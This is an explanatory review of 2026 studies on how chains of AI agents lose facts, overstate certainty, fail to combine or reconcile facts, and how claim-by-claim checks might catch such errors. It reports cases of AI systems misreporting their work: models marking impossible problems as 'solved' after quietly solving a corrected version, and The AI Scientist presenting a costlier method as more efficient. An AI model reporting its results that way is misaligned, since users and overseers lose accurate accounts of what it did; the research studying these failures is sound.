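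The constant-rate model, which overestimated the damage from document edits in DELEGATE-52, also overestimated the losses for JSON. If JSON had kept losing 20 percent of the remaining facts at each handoff, 26 percent would have been left after six handoffs, but about 75 percent were. For precise prose, the same calculation predicts 79 percent, close to the measured 82 percent.

The format hardly mattered for the strong model. Precise prose preserved every fact and used about a quarter fewer tokens than JSON. Asking the model to explain at each handoff which item was most urgent made its output 24 to 53 percent longer but changed the share of surviving facts by less than two percentage points. Zeng proposes having a strong model convert the brief to JSON first if a chain must use weak models, but didn't test this.

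### A planted error

Zeng also tested whether a structured format helps a chain correct mistakes. After the third handoff, a program replaced the name of a task's owner with one that appeared nowhere else in the brief. In one brief, Felix Okafor became Hassan Petrov. The weak model then passed on the altered message and an unaltered copy three more times.

The wrong name survived in 83 to 100 percent of the chains, depending on the format, compared with 86 to 100 percent for the right name in the unaltered copies. The model preserved the error about as well as the truth. This matches the errors traced in real research systems, where an invented claim could reach the final report through agents that copied it correctly. Key-value lines, one of the formats that lost the most facts, were also the most likely to lose the error.

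The wrong name did not clearly damage the other eleven facts. However, the samples were small, and the data are consistent with a loss of up to 13 points in free prose.

Nothing else in the message could reveal the planted error, so even a perfect reader would have had no reason to doubt Hassan Petrov. The result therefore doesn't show that models also pass on errors they could notice, such as a deadline that falls before the start date. Zeng ran this test only with the weak model.

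The study is also narrow. It has a single author, the briefs follow templates, and the two models differ in much more than size. The strong model was also the grader, although the word-matching measure, which needs no grader, gave similar results. Real notes are longer and messier, and their writers may not know which details the next agent will need.

### Why other studies found a collapse

Zeng contrasts these results with a fall in accuracy from 90.7 to 22.5 percent over five stages. The figures come from the first version of a paper by Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*. They gave GPT-4.1 mini 200 exam questions with four options each:

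| Agents in the chain | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90.7% |
| 2 | 41.2% |
| 3 | 43.5% |
| 5 | 22.5% |

Guessing would give 25 percent, so the five agents did no better than chance. The setup makes this much less surprising, because the later agents get the question and its options only if the first agent happens to repeat them. In the chain of three, the first agent reads the question and writes two or three paragraphs about it, with instructions not to answer. The second agent sees only those paragraphs and reasons about the options. The third sees only the second agent's text and picks a letter.

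Ao and colleagues hid the question on purpose, so that any change in accuracy would come from the messages. The experiment confirms that later agents can't recover what an earlier one leaves out, but it gives little evidence of how well a model passes on information when that is its job. Most of the drop in accuracy, about 50 points, came at the first handoff, and a third agent made no further difference.

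In another version, the agents passed on a probability for each option instead of prose. On 50 of the questions, a chain of three agents scored 75.2 percent this way, compared with 58.1 percent for prose. Ao and colleagues attribute the improvement to the format. However, an agent that gives a probability for each option has effectively answered the question, which the first agent in the prose chain wasn't allowed to do. The format may have helped, but so may letting the first agent answer, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

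Zeng's explanation for the conflict is that a chain collapses if its stages transform the content or if the model is weak, but a strong model can restate a message without losing much. The exam chain fits the first condition. The translation experiment seems to fit the second, because its models were small and had instructions to preserve all of the meaning.

*Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) provides a better test, using Gemini 3.0 Flash, which is far stronger than the small models that lost facts in the other experiments. Ghafouri and Ferrara passed a 195-word news article about library renovations through 100 handoffs and tracked 26 details. At each step, the model was told to share "the important parts" with the next agent. On average, 34 percent of the details survived. Most of the loss came in the first 20 handoffs, and the text shrank to about 50 words.

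This supports Zeng's explanation, because a capable model lost most of the details once its instructions let it choose what to keep. The evidence is indirect, since the two experiments used different texts, models and numbers of handoffs. None of these studies ran the same model on the same briefs with both instructions, which would settle the matter.

The most important factor, though, seems to be whether the instructions let a model leave things out, so "transform" is probably too broad a word for the cause. Agents in research systems usually condense what they read, so Zeng's 97 percent is closer to a best case than to a forecast for these systems.

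In the library article, the name of the city always survived and amounts of money usually did, but percentages, quotations and hedges disappeared quickly. Half of the hedges were gone after a single handoff. One of them was a councilman's argument that the budget was "likely to increase". Zeng's briefs contain names, numbers, deadlines and rules but no hedges, so even a perfect score on them doesn't show that a chain preserves uncertainty.

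### From "may" to "is"

A radiologist wrote, "Airspace consolidation is noted within the right lower lobe concerning for pneumonia." A model simplifying this for a patient described a cloudy area in the lower right lung, "indicating a strong likelihood of pneumonia". The simplified version keeps the finding, its location and the suspected disease, so twelve questions like Zeng's could all get the right answer. But the radiologist raised pneumonia as a concern, which doesn't support telling the patient that it is very likely.

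An agent that receives only the second sentence cannot tell that the radiologist was unsure. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this kind of loss at a handoff "confidence laundering" (*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*).

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the source of the radiology example, measures how often rewriting changes the certainty of a sentence. A model judge, GPT-5.4 mini, compares the original and rewritten sentences without being told which is which. It rates which one states the main finding with more certainty, on a five-point scale with "no clear difference" in the middle. The judge then compares them again in the opposite order, and if the two verdicts favor different sentences, the pair counts as a tie.

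The researchers checked the judge against 129 people on 240 pairs, and found that people agreed only weakly with each other. The judge's correlation with the average human verdict was 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual, so it seems to be a reasonable substitute for one person's opinion.

They tested five models on 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. The table gives the share of sentences whose certainty changed:

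| Model | Finding, paraphrased | Finding, rewritten as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

Some of these changes are probably noise, given how much people disagree about certainty. But noise should produce about as many increases as decreases, and most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. News style explains only part of the change, since the models also changed the certainty in many plain paraphrases. News articles about the same findings had a different level of certainty in only 24 percent of cases, although their writers may have had more context than one sentence.

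Some models lowered certainty more often than they raised it. Llama did so in the radiology sentences. Among the larger models tested on news rewriting, GPT-5.4 lowered certainty in 31 percent of cases and raised it in 15 percent, while Claude Opus 4.7 raised it in 32 percent and lowered it in 24 percent. Both kinds of change are errors, but a false increase is usually worse in a research report because the reader may act on it.

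Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absurdly sure ("mathematical fact"), and sent each through 100 handoffs. The tentative versions became more certain, the assertive ones became less so, and all ended near 4.4 on a certainty scale from 0 to 10. Real findings are rarely as assertive as the extreme versions, so a pull toward a moderate tone would mostly make them sound more certain. That pull can't fully explain the increases, because Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also raised the certainty of about 20 percent of the already confident scientific findings.

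### Repetition, instructions and temperature

Belem and colleagues also had each model paraphrase its own output five times. With scientific findings, most of the change happened in the first rewrite. With radiology sentences, the change kept growing, and the share of sentences that Claude Haiku 4.5 had made more certain rose from 20 percent after one rewrite to 40 percent after five. The share that had become less certain stayed roughly flat for every model. Radiology sentences contain about three times as many hedges and similar words as the scientific findings, so there may have been more left to remove in later rewrites.

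The same bias appeared when models paraphrased, simplified or summarized whole scientific abstracts. Certainty changed in 15 to 25 percent of the claims the researchers could match, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. These figures are less reliable than those for single sentences, because the researchers haven't yet validated the matching method against human judgments.

Instructions reduced these changes in certainty but did not eliminate them. When the researchers told the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty, the share of sentences whose certainty changed fell from 50.6 to 40.1 percent for paraphrases of scientific findings and from 64.3 to 41.9 percent for news. In the scientific paraphrases, increases in certainty fell from about 27 to 19 percent of sentences and decreases from about 24 to 21 percent, so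 the models no longer raised certainty more often than they lowered it.

Lowering the temperature made this problem worse, although it had helped preserve facts in the translation chains. At a temperature of zero, changes in certainty were 9 to 20 percent more common, and most of the additional changes were increases. This may be because the most likely wording of a finding is often more confident than the original.

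## All the facts available, but the wrong conclusion

A chain of agents can pass on every fact with its certainty intact and still reach a wrong conclusion. Suppose, as an invented example, that the town of Ellerby wants to open a second filter plant on 1 October. A report on the project makes three correct statements:

- The council can't order the plant's pump before it meets on 15 July.
- The manufacturer delivers a pump 12 weeks after the order.
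- The plant can't run without the pump.

The report concludes that the plant can open on 1 October, which is wrong because the pump can't arrive before 7 October. Only the three statements together rule out the opening date. A check of each statement against its source would find no error, and a citation test that exempts inferences would skip the conclusion.

### Two agents with half the facts each

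*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when the facts needed for a conclusion are split between two agents. It used 32 kinds of puzzle in three families. Most of the spatial puzzles ask for a path, for example through a maze. The relational puzzles ask how members of a network are connected, such as who is whose ancestor in a family tree. The constraint puzzles ask for an arrangement, such as a meeting schedule across time zones, that meets several conditions.

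A program splits each puzzle so that neither half is enough to solve it. Two copies of a model get one half each and exchange messages until one of them declares the task finished, or until they have made 50 exchanges. The answer gets a score from 0 to 1. The collaboration tax is the difference between the score of one copy that sees the whole puzzle and the score of the pair:

$$\text{tax} = s_{\text{solo}} - s_{\text{pair}}$$

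In another condition, one copy of the model gets both halves, in the same form the pair would see them. This separates the difficulty of merging two partial descriptions from the difficulty of merging them through conversation.

| Puzzle family | One agent, whole puzzle | One agent, both halves | Two agents, one half each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 |
| Relational | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 |
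| Constraint | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 |

(The figures are averages over 11 models.)

A single agent with both halves kept 93 to 97 percent of its score, so most of the loss came from the conversation rather than the reasoning. In pairs, the weakest models lost about half of their solo score. GPT-5 lost much less, scoring about 0.99 alone and 0.93 in a pair, and two other strong models did better in pairs than alone on the constraint puzzles. Stronger models have come out since, so the loss is probably smaller now.

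### Four points of failure

The researchers grouped 700 descriptions of failed dialogues and found four points at which a dialogue can go wrong:

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| An agent invents a fact | Claude Sonnet 4.5 swaps rows and columns when it lists the walls on its map, and the pair plans a route around walls that don't exist. |
| Nobody asks for a missing fact | Two copies of GPT-4o mini take turns announcing clues to a logic puzzle but never ask for one. They get 1 of 12 entries right. |
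| Nobody states the combined picture | Two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro agree on the first step through a maze and then end the task. |
| An agent acts before its partner has checked the answer | Two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro end another maze task with a route that goes through a wall. |

In the last dialogue, the first agent can see the start of the maze and asks its partner where the goal is and what the right half looks like. The partner replies with a combined map, which shows a wall in the square to the right of the start. In the same message, it proposes a route through that square, lists the square as open when going over the route step by step, and declares the task finished, so the first agent never gets a chance to compare the route with the map.

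A language model checked every dialogue for the four failures, and its verdicts agreed moderately to substantially with those of four experts. The model found at least two of the failures in 67 percent of the unsuccessful dialogues and none in 13 percent.

Sun and colleagues then added four rules to the agents' instructions. An agent had to name the source of every figure, ask its partner a specific question in its second message, and write out the combined facts before proposing an answer. The partner had to redo the work before either agent could finish.

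| Rules in force | Share of the tax removed |
|---|---|
| All four | 38% ± 14 |
| All but naming sources | 28% ± 15 |
| All but asking a question | 18% ± 13 |
| All but stating the combined facts | 36% ± 14 |
| All but redoing the work | 10% ± 13 |

(The figures after ± are half the width of the 95 percent confidence intervals.)

Redoing the work and asking a question seem to have helped most, although the intervals overlap. Stating the combined facts made almost no difference, which is surprising because failing to state them was the best single predictor of the tax in the original dialogues. Perhaps an agent that has to redo its partner's work combines the facts anyway.

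The size of the overall gain is uncertain. In the main results, the score rose by 0.079, but a comparison of dialogue lengths gives averages of 0.402 before and 0.439 after, a gain of about half that. These scores are far below those of the strong pairs, so the test is probably more informative about weaker models. The rules also made the dialogues 43 percent longer in characters, though the dialogues took fewer turns.

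### Passing on facts instead of verdicts

An agent can also fail its partner by sending a correct conclusion without the facts behind it. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) describe a customer who orders one of two equally common types of connector. One agent knows which type the customer ordered, and the other knows which type arrived. Each correctly puts the chance of a match at 50 percent. They learn nothing from exchanging these estimates and must exchange the types to find out whether the right connector arrived.

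In a test based on this idea, the agents' probabilities led to 44 correct predictions out of 60, even when a program combined them with the best available formula. A model that received the underlying specifications instead got all 60 right. But when the facts were independent readings from several sensors, the probabilities were enough to recover the exact answer. A verdict can therefore replace the facts only if each fact bears on the question separately, and agents often can't know in advance whether that is true.

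Chu and Shen also confirmed that asking first helps. One agent held a table of 16 or 64 entries, and the other knew which entry mattered. With messages limited to 64 tokens, the pair was right in all 100 cases when the second agent began by saying which entry it needed, and in 74 when the first agent had to send what it could without knowing. The advantage disappeared when a more compact code let the whole table fit into the message.

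Human groups have similar trouble. A meta-analysis cited in *Consilience* (2026) found that they talk much more about what everyone already knows than about what only one member knows, and that they are less likely to find the right answer when the facts are split among members.

### Reading every card and choosing the wrong ones

A single model can also fail to combine facts that are all in front of it. Dai, Wang and Xie (2026), in *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, tested this with eight open vision-language models, which take images as well as text and had 3 to 32 billion parameters. The model sees two to eight cards, each with an item's cost, weight, value, color, type and list of compatible items. It has to choose three (or two, if there are only two cards) that meet conditions like these:

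- The total cost is at most 26, and the total weight at most 16.
- At least one item is yellow.
- At most one item is of type alpha.
- All chosen items are compatible with each other.

Exactly one combination is valid. When shown one card at a time, seven of the eight models read every fact correctly, and the eighth read almost every fact correctly. But when shown eight cards, they chose the valid combination in only 5 to 20 percent of cases. Replacing the images with text raised the range to 10 to 34 percent, so misreading the images is only part of the explanation.

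To check whether the models misread the cards when they saw all of them at once, the researchers asked about each fact with the full set visible and kept only the cases in which the model got every fact right. Qwen2.5-VL-3B still chose correctly in only 5.8 percent of 362 such cases. Four models found the right cards in 66 to 98 percent of cases when the prompt described those cards by their attributes, so finding them wasn't the main problem either.

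The researchers also tried each kind of condition separately. Dropping conditions makes more combinations valid, so the scores have to be compared with guessing. There are 56 ways to choose three cards from eight, and dividing the average number of valid combinations by 56 gives the rate for a random choice:

| Conditions in force | Valid answers | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Color and type | 90–96% | 65% |
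| Cost and weight | 37–56% | 27% |
| Compatibility | 12–48% | 6% |
| All | 6–14% | 2% |

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the three separate rates are 95.25, 49.5 and 29.75 percent. Their product is 14.0 percent, close to the 13.25 percent the model scored with all the conditions. This is a rough calculation for one model, but it suggests that the combined score can be this low even if the conditions don't interfere with each other, because each one may add another chance to fail.

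Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, reaches a similar conclusion about rules for writing, such as a banned letter or a fixed number of paragraphs. With eight rules, 15 models followed each rule about 41 percent of the time on average, but followed all eight in only 5.7 percent of texts. Vasileva found that the failures were nearly independent, so a model's chance of following every rule is roughly the product of its chances of following each one. Raising the 41 percent average to the eighth power gives less than 0.1 percent, but the models differ widely, and the best ones probably account for most of the complete successes. Planning the text first didn't help, and retries let the models handle only one or two more rules.

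Dai and colleagues found the same gap in a path-finding task. Each card shows a one-way connection between two places and its cost, and the model has to find the cheapest path. Four models read every connection correctly, but their accuracy at finding the path fell from 94 percent or more with 4 cards to between 13 and 43 percent with 16, although the right path always had three connections. Those connections were also the cheapest and had the lowest card numbers, which made the task easier than it looks, but a stricter version without these clues showed the same gap.

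### Evidence from internal activity

The researchers also looked for traces of the solution inside the models by training simple classifiers, called probes, on the models' internal activity just before they answered. With eight cards shown as images, the probes could identify to some degree which cards belonged to the solution (an AUC of 0.69 to 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). They were worse at predicting whether the model would answer correctly (0.52 to 0.61). A probe may pick up information the model doesn't use, so these results don't mean the model had solved the problem internally.

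In another experiment, the researchers made a wrong card look attractive, for example by lowering its cost, and kept the cases where this led the model to a wrong answer. They then replaced the model's internal activity with activity recorded when it saw the original cards. With four cards, doing this in the first layer corrected 96 percent of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's errors, as expected, because it is nearly the same as showing the model the original cards. The replacement still corrected 88 percent about two thirds of the way through the network, but only 3 percent at about three quarters. By then, the model had probably already used the information that led to its answer.

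### Reasoning first, or leaving the combination to a program

Most of these tests required an immediate answer. When Dai and colleagues let Qwen3-VL-8B reason through the cards and conditions first, its score on 195 eight-card cases rose from 5.6 to 48.2 percent. They conclude that a sizable gap remains even with explicit reasoning, but only 53 percent of the responses contained a readable final answer. If these included all the correct answers, about 90 percent of the readable answers were right, and most of the remaining failures were responses with no readable answer. The model may have failed to finish the hardest cases, but much of the original gap seems to come from having to answer without reasoning first.

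The researchers also split the work between the model and an ordinary program. The model copies the facts from the cards into a structured list, and the program tries every combination. With eight cards, the results were:

| Model | Model answers directly | Model chooses from its own list | Program chooses from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 5.8% | 5.3% | 92.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 11.8% | 10.5% | 96.8% |
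| Gemma-3-12B | 14.0% | 10.3% | 89.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 10.3% | 3.0% | 0.5% |

Writing the facts down didn't help the models choose, but it let the program choose. Gemma-3-4B failed because it left cards off almost all of its lists. Across all the tests, a list led the program to exactly one solution in 3,137 cases, and that solution was correct every time. When a list was incomplete or led to no solution or several, the program gave no answer, which is much safer than guessing.

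The remedy depends on two things that are harder to get in research. First, the program received the conditions in a form it could use, so the model didn't have to work out which ones applied. Second, the extracted facts must include how things are related. In *IterSynth* (2026), a search agent's summary sometimes recorded two items and their attributes but not how they were connected. The agent then reached a wrong conclusion even though it had found every fact it needed.

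### Missing facts and contradictory facts

The facts supplied for a real decision often contradict each other, which the cards never do. In *Solving Versus Verifying* (2026), Sadowski and Chudziak adapted 91 questions about US federal income tax. They made 78 versions by removing a necessary number, such as a person's income, and another 108 by adding a statement that contradicted the person's marital status, filing status or number of dependents. The model had to return the tax owed, or an empty value if the facts didn't determine it.

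In one case, Alice earned $39,212 and filed separately from her husband Bob, so she owed $6,621 in tax. When her income was removed from the text, GPT-5 mini gave no answer. When the text said both that the couple filed jointly and that they filed separately, the model again answered $6,621. It pointed out the contradiction when it was asked, in a separate call, only to check the facts.

| Model | Original cases solved | No answer: missing fact | No answer: contradiction | Contradiction flagged when asked to check |
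|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 96.7% | 64.5% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 93.4% | 27.4% | 14.8% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6% | 92.3% | 4.6% | 79.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 89.4% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.7% | 59.8% | 7.4% | 68.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.9% | 85.0% | 43.2% | 77.2% |

All six models withheld an answer more often when a fact was missing than when two facts conflicted. Sadowski and Chudziak suggest that a missing fact leaves a step that the model can't carry out, while a contradiction still leaves a usable value for every step. The comparison is imperfect because the missing facts were numbers and the conflicting ones were categories.

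The check was much weaker on dependents, where the four best solvers flagged 30 to 59 percent of the conflicts. Many of those weren't strict contradictions, since a person can have a child who doesn't legally count as a dependent. The check was also useless as a general test of the input, because it reported a missing fact in 80 percent of the original cases. But it worked well when used only to detect contradictions. Withholding the answer whenever the check reported a contradiction raised the share of contradictory cases in which answers were withheld to between 71 and 83 percent, and lowered accuracy on the original cases by at most 5 points.

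### Does skill at solving predict noticing?

In the tax cases, models that are better at solving don't seem to be better at withholding an answer when the facts contradict each other. The four best solvers withheld an answer on at most 15 percent of the contradictory cases, while the worst, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did so on 43 percent. But it also withheld an answer on 16.5 percent of the original cases, so part of its score reflects a general tendency to withhold answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 had to answer without reasoning first, which probably explains why they solved so few cases.

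In a larger and more recent test, *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each with one solvable version and one physically impossible version. Models that solved more problems generally rejected more of the impossible ones (a rank correlation of 0.70), but there were large exceptions. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of 25 separate problems and rejected 28 of the 30 impossible ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 and rejected only 7. GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 30.

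A model can also notice a flaw in a problem and still mark the problem as solved. Three recent Claude models failed to reject an impossible problem in 12 of 90 cases, and in all 12 the reply mentioned the flaw. In 11 of them, the model solved a corrected problem and marked the original as "solved". In one problem, a gauge reading shows the end of a beam moving down, although the other data imply that it lifts. Claude Fable 5.1 pointed out the inconsistency, ignored the reading and gave the solution for a lifted beam. A person who read the whole reply would learn of the inconsistency, but an agent that received only the status and the numbers would not.

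The format of the answer therefore matters. When Yang and Wang replaced the option "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the defect and a reason, Claude Opus 5 rejected all 30 impossible problems, up from 12. However, three of the four models tested this way solved fewer of the valid problems. The effect of the answer format also casts some doubt on the tax results. A model that could return only a number or an empty value could not write "$6,621 if they filed separately", so some of the models may have detected more contradictions than they reported.

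### From puzzles to reports

These failures are easy to measure in puzzles because each puzzle has a known answer. Puzzle failure rates probably overstate the problem in reports, where many sentences depend on only one or two facts and a writer can mention a conflict or leave a question open. Many of the tested models were also small or had to answer immediately.

A score for exact answers can overstate how much a system got right, because a question tests only the facts it needs. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answers, Wrong States*, gave groups of agents medical and disaster-response questions with misleading information mixed in. The agents answered 64.7 percent of the questions correctly, but scored 43.1 percent on whether their shared record kept the true facts and left out the false ones. A report presents much more of that record than a single answer, so it would expose more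 of the errors.

Similar failures occur in reports. *ReportLogic* (2026) describes reports whose sections don't fit together, and in which phrases like "therefore, in the long run" join passages with no reasoning between them. It is hard to tell how common this is, because it barely affects the usual scores. For *DREAM* (2026), researchers planted flaws such as circular arguments in fluent reports. Scores on RACE, the quality measure from DeepResearch Bench, fell by only about 9 percent on average, and several flawed reports scored higher than the sound ones. Scores on a measure designed to test reasoning fell by about 40 percent.

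Sun and colleagues expect their four points of failure to apply to open-ended work such as reviewing code, where an invented fact might be a function that doesn't exist. They haven't tested this, and they expect the failure that matters most to vary with the kind of work. A program can take over combining the facts only if someone can write down the conditions. It could easily find that Ellerby's pump will arrive too late, but it couldn't judge whether a study of 40 households justifies building a second plant.

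## Checks on claims between stages and in the final report

Many of the errors in the earlier sections each arose at a particular handoff, where comparing the new text with its inputs could have caught them. Hirsch and colleagues made such comparisons afterward to find out which agent had introduced each error. A system could also make them while it works and send any sentence that fails back to the agent that wrote it. To do this, it needs a record of what each claim is based on.

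### A record for each claim

In February 2026, Rasheed and colleagues proposed that research agents keep such a record, so that a reader can audit a report claim by claim. It takes the form of a graph with three kinds of entries:

- sources, each with its address, the relevant excerpt and the time of retrieval
- reasoning steps, each with the inference, its type and the model that made it
- claims, each with its wording and its place in the report

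Every link between two entries is labeled "supports", "contradicts", "refines" or "prerequisite". A "supports" link also has a strength between 0 and 1. A reader can follow the links from any sentence in the report back to the excerpts it is based on.

Ordinary logs list the searches, the pages and the code that ran, but not which passage a sentence relies on or why the model used one source rather than another. Running the system again doesn't answer those questions, because the model may make different choices the second time. Rasheed and colleagues give the example of The AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and writes papers about them. It was meant to reduce the resources needed to train a neural network without losing accuracy. Its method improved accuracy but needed 23 percent more computation, and the paper still presented the method as more efficient. Independent evaluators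 spent hours reading code and logs to work out what had happened.

The graph also keeps contradictions visible. A "contradicts" link and a note on how the system resolved the conflict stay in the record even if the draft leaves out one side. Rasheed and colleagues want to measure this as the share of source contradictions that the system reports. Someone would first have to find all the contradictions, which takes a lot of work. Their other measures are the share of claims with a complete path to a source, the share of citations that support their claims, and the minutes an expert needs to check a claim.

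The paper offers a worked example instead of an experiment. The example has four sources and three claims. A system without the graph scores 0.33 for complete paths, 0.25 for valid citations and 0 for reported contradictions, while a system with the graph scores 1.0 on all three. These scores illustrate the definitions but aren't evidence that a real system would achieve them. The failures the paper collects are good evidence that the problem exists, but weaker evidence for this remedy, since a model would have to fill in the graph and could wrongly record a passage as supporting a claim. Rasheed and colleagues answer the objection that graphs add too much overhead by saying that automated checks take milliseconds per claim. That is plausible for checking whether a link exists, but deciding whether the passage supports the claim requires careful reading and takes much longer.

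### An illustration with two handoffs

A simpler record is a table with one row per claim. In this invented example, a system writes about the water filter plant in Ellerby. Sources A, B and C are the town's website, the newspaper and the household study from the earlier example. Source D is the council's accounts, E is an engineer's report and F is the manufacturer's brochure.

| Row | Source passage | Figures | Certainty | Draft | Final text |
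|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "The plant cost £2.4 million" (D) | £2.4 million | stated as fact | The plant cost £2.4 million (D). | The plant cost £4.2 million (D). |
| 2 | "The plant may have contributed, but a dry summer could also explain the change" (C) | none | possible | The plant may have contributed to better health (C). | The plant contributed to better health (C). |
| 3 | "The 40 households reported less stomach illness from June 2021" (C) | 40, June 2021 | stated as fact | Forty households reported less illness from June 2021 (C). | Forty households reported less illness from June 2021. |
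| 4 | "In service since March 2021" (A) | March 2021 | stated as fact | The plant opened in March 2021 (A). | unchanged |
| 5 | "In service since September 2021" (B) | September 2021 | stated as fact | The plant opened in September 2021 (B). | unchanged |
| 6 | "The plant can filter up to 900 cubic meters a day" (E) | 900 | stated as fact | The plant filters 900 cubic meters a day (E). | unchanged |
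| 7 | "The filter removes 99.9 percent of bacteria" (F) | 99.9% | stated as fact | The filter removes 99.9 percent of bacteria (F). | unchanged |
| – | none | – | – | – | The plant has saved the town money (D). |

After each handoff, the system checks every sentence to see whether the passage supports it, whether its figures and level of certainty are unchanged, whether its citation is still there, and whether it agrees with the other claims.

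| Invented error | Appears in | Support | Figures | Certainty | Citation | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost changes to £4.2 million | final text | caught | caught | – | – | – |
| "May have" disappears | final text | perhaps | – | caught | – | – |
| Citation disappears | final text | – | – | – | caught | – |
| Two opening dates | draft | – | – | – | – | caught |
| "Up to 900" becomes "900" | draft | caught | – | – | – | – |
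| Savings added | final text | caught | – | – | – | – |
| Dry summer left out | draft | – | – | – | – | – |
| Brochure's figure is false | source | – | – | – | – | – |

The support test catches the most errors, but its results depend on how strict the judge is. A judge that accepts a sentence when the passage supports most of it could easily miss the problem with "contributed", so a separate test for certainty is useful.

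All five tests fail to detect that the dry summer was left out, because they check the sentences in the new text and none of those is wrong. The system could also look for information in the table that is missing from the text, but a summary has to leave things out, so this would flag many harmless omissions. The brochure's figure passes because the tests only compare the text with its sources.

The tests need to use the stored passage, not just the previous stage's text. Otherwise, a claim's certainty could change slightly at each stage without failing a test. A claim invented at an earlier stage could also pass, as in the errors that Hirsch and colleagues traced.

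A simple program can compare figures and citations, although it may wrongly flag a change from "40" to "Forty". The other tests need a model judge. The judge that Belem and colleagues used for certainty agreed only moderately with people, so a real system would miss some changes that the table marks as caught.

### The cost of looking for contradictions

Four of the tests need one comparison per claim. The consistency test needs one per pair, and $n$ claims make $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so a report with 100 claims has 4,950. Suppose 5 of these pairs are contradictions, and a judge finds 4 of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of the other pairs. A reviewer then gets about 50 false alarms along with the 4 real contradictions, and may well stop reading the flags. To bring the false alarms down to about 5, the judge would have to wrongly flag only one in a thousand consistent pairs.

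Even a perfect comparison of pairs would miss the problem with Ellerby's second plant, because only three statements taken together rule out the opening date. Checking every group of three among the same 100 claims would take 161,700 comparisons.

The obvious solution is to compare only claims that could plausibly conflict. ConflictScore does this indirectly by comparing claims with documents instead of with each other. *Too much evidence, too little time* (Bâra and Oprea, 2026) describes SCEPTER, a system that filters the claims themselves. It takes a patient description, searches the medical database PubMed and has a language model extract claims from the abstracts. Each claim gets a relationship type, such as "increases", "decreases", "associated" or "no effect".

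The program then flags two claims if they meet both of these conditions:

- Their wording has a similarity between 0.5 and 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1 that counts shared words and gives rare words more weight.
- Their relationship types are opposed, such as "increases" and "decreases", or "associated" and "no effect".

The program treats two claims as being about different topics if their similarity is below 0.5, and merges them as duplicates if it is 0.8 or above. In 150 student counseling cases, SCEPTER extracted 69 claims and flagged 6 pairs per case on average. Since 69 claims make 2,346 pairs, the filter removes more than 99 percent of them.

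The filter can miss several kinds of contradiction, though. Contradictory claims worded differently, such as "caffeine worsens sleep" and "coffee has no effect on insomnia", may score below 0.5. Conflicting dates and amounts have no opposed relationship types, so the filter would miss the conflict between Ellerby's two opening dates.

More seriously, the clearest contradictions can look like duplicates. "High caffeine intake increases anxiety in students" and "High caffeine intake decreases anxiety in students" share six of their seven words, so their similarity would be 0.86 if all words had equal weight. The program would then merge them, keep whichever claim scored higher, and list both papers as its sources. Bâra and Oprea explicitly treat claims this similar as duplicates even if their relationship types differ. Comparing relationship types before merging would fix this.

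Bâra and Oprea don't report how many of the flagged pairs were real contradictions or how many the filter missed. Five psychologists gave the presentation of contradictory findings an encouraging 4.9 out of 5 for usefulness, but that rating doesn't measure the filter's accuracy. The number of flagged pairs also seems unstable. For one patient, a stricter relevance threshold reduced the papers from 78 to 46 but raised the flagged pairs from 1 to 8. Bâra and Oprea suggest that off-topic papers had diluted the claims, but dilution can lower the share of pairs that conflict without removing any existing conflict. It seems more likely that the model extracted different claims each time, or that the word weights shifted because they depend on the whole collection.

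### Checking claims against the wider literature

If a report repeats a false claim from a brochure and cites the brochure, the claim will pass any check that only compares it with the cited page. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) instead checks each sentence against the scientific literature, whether or not the sentence has a citation. A sentence counts as supported only if reliable sources back every part of it and no equally credible source contradicts any part.

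To test a checker, the researchers needed sentences with correct labels. They recruited doctoral students, had research systems write reports on questions from the students' specialties, and asked the students to judge the most important and risky sentences. They also mixed in hidden test sentences whose correct labels they already knew. The test set has 143 of these, including 120 in which the researchers had planted an error, such as a reversed cause or a missing qualifier. The students knew that there were hidden tests and that they had to pass them to receive full pay.

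Working alone, the students judged 60.8 percent of the hidden sentences correctly. They would have scored about 84 percent by marking every hidden sentence as unsupported. They didn't know how many errors to expect, and they probably accepted many sentences because they sounded right.

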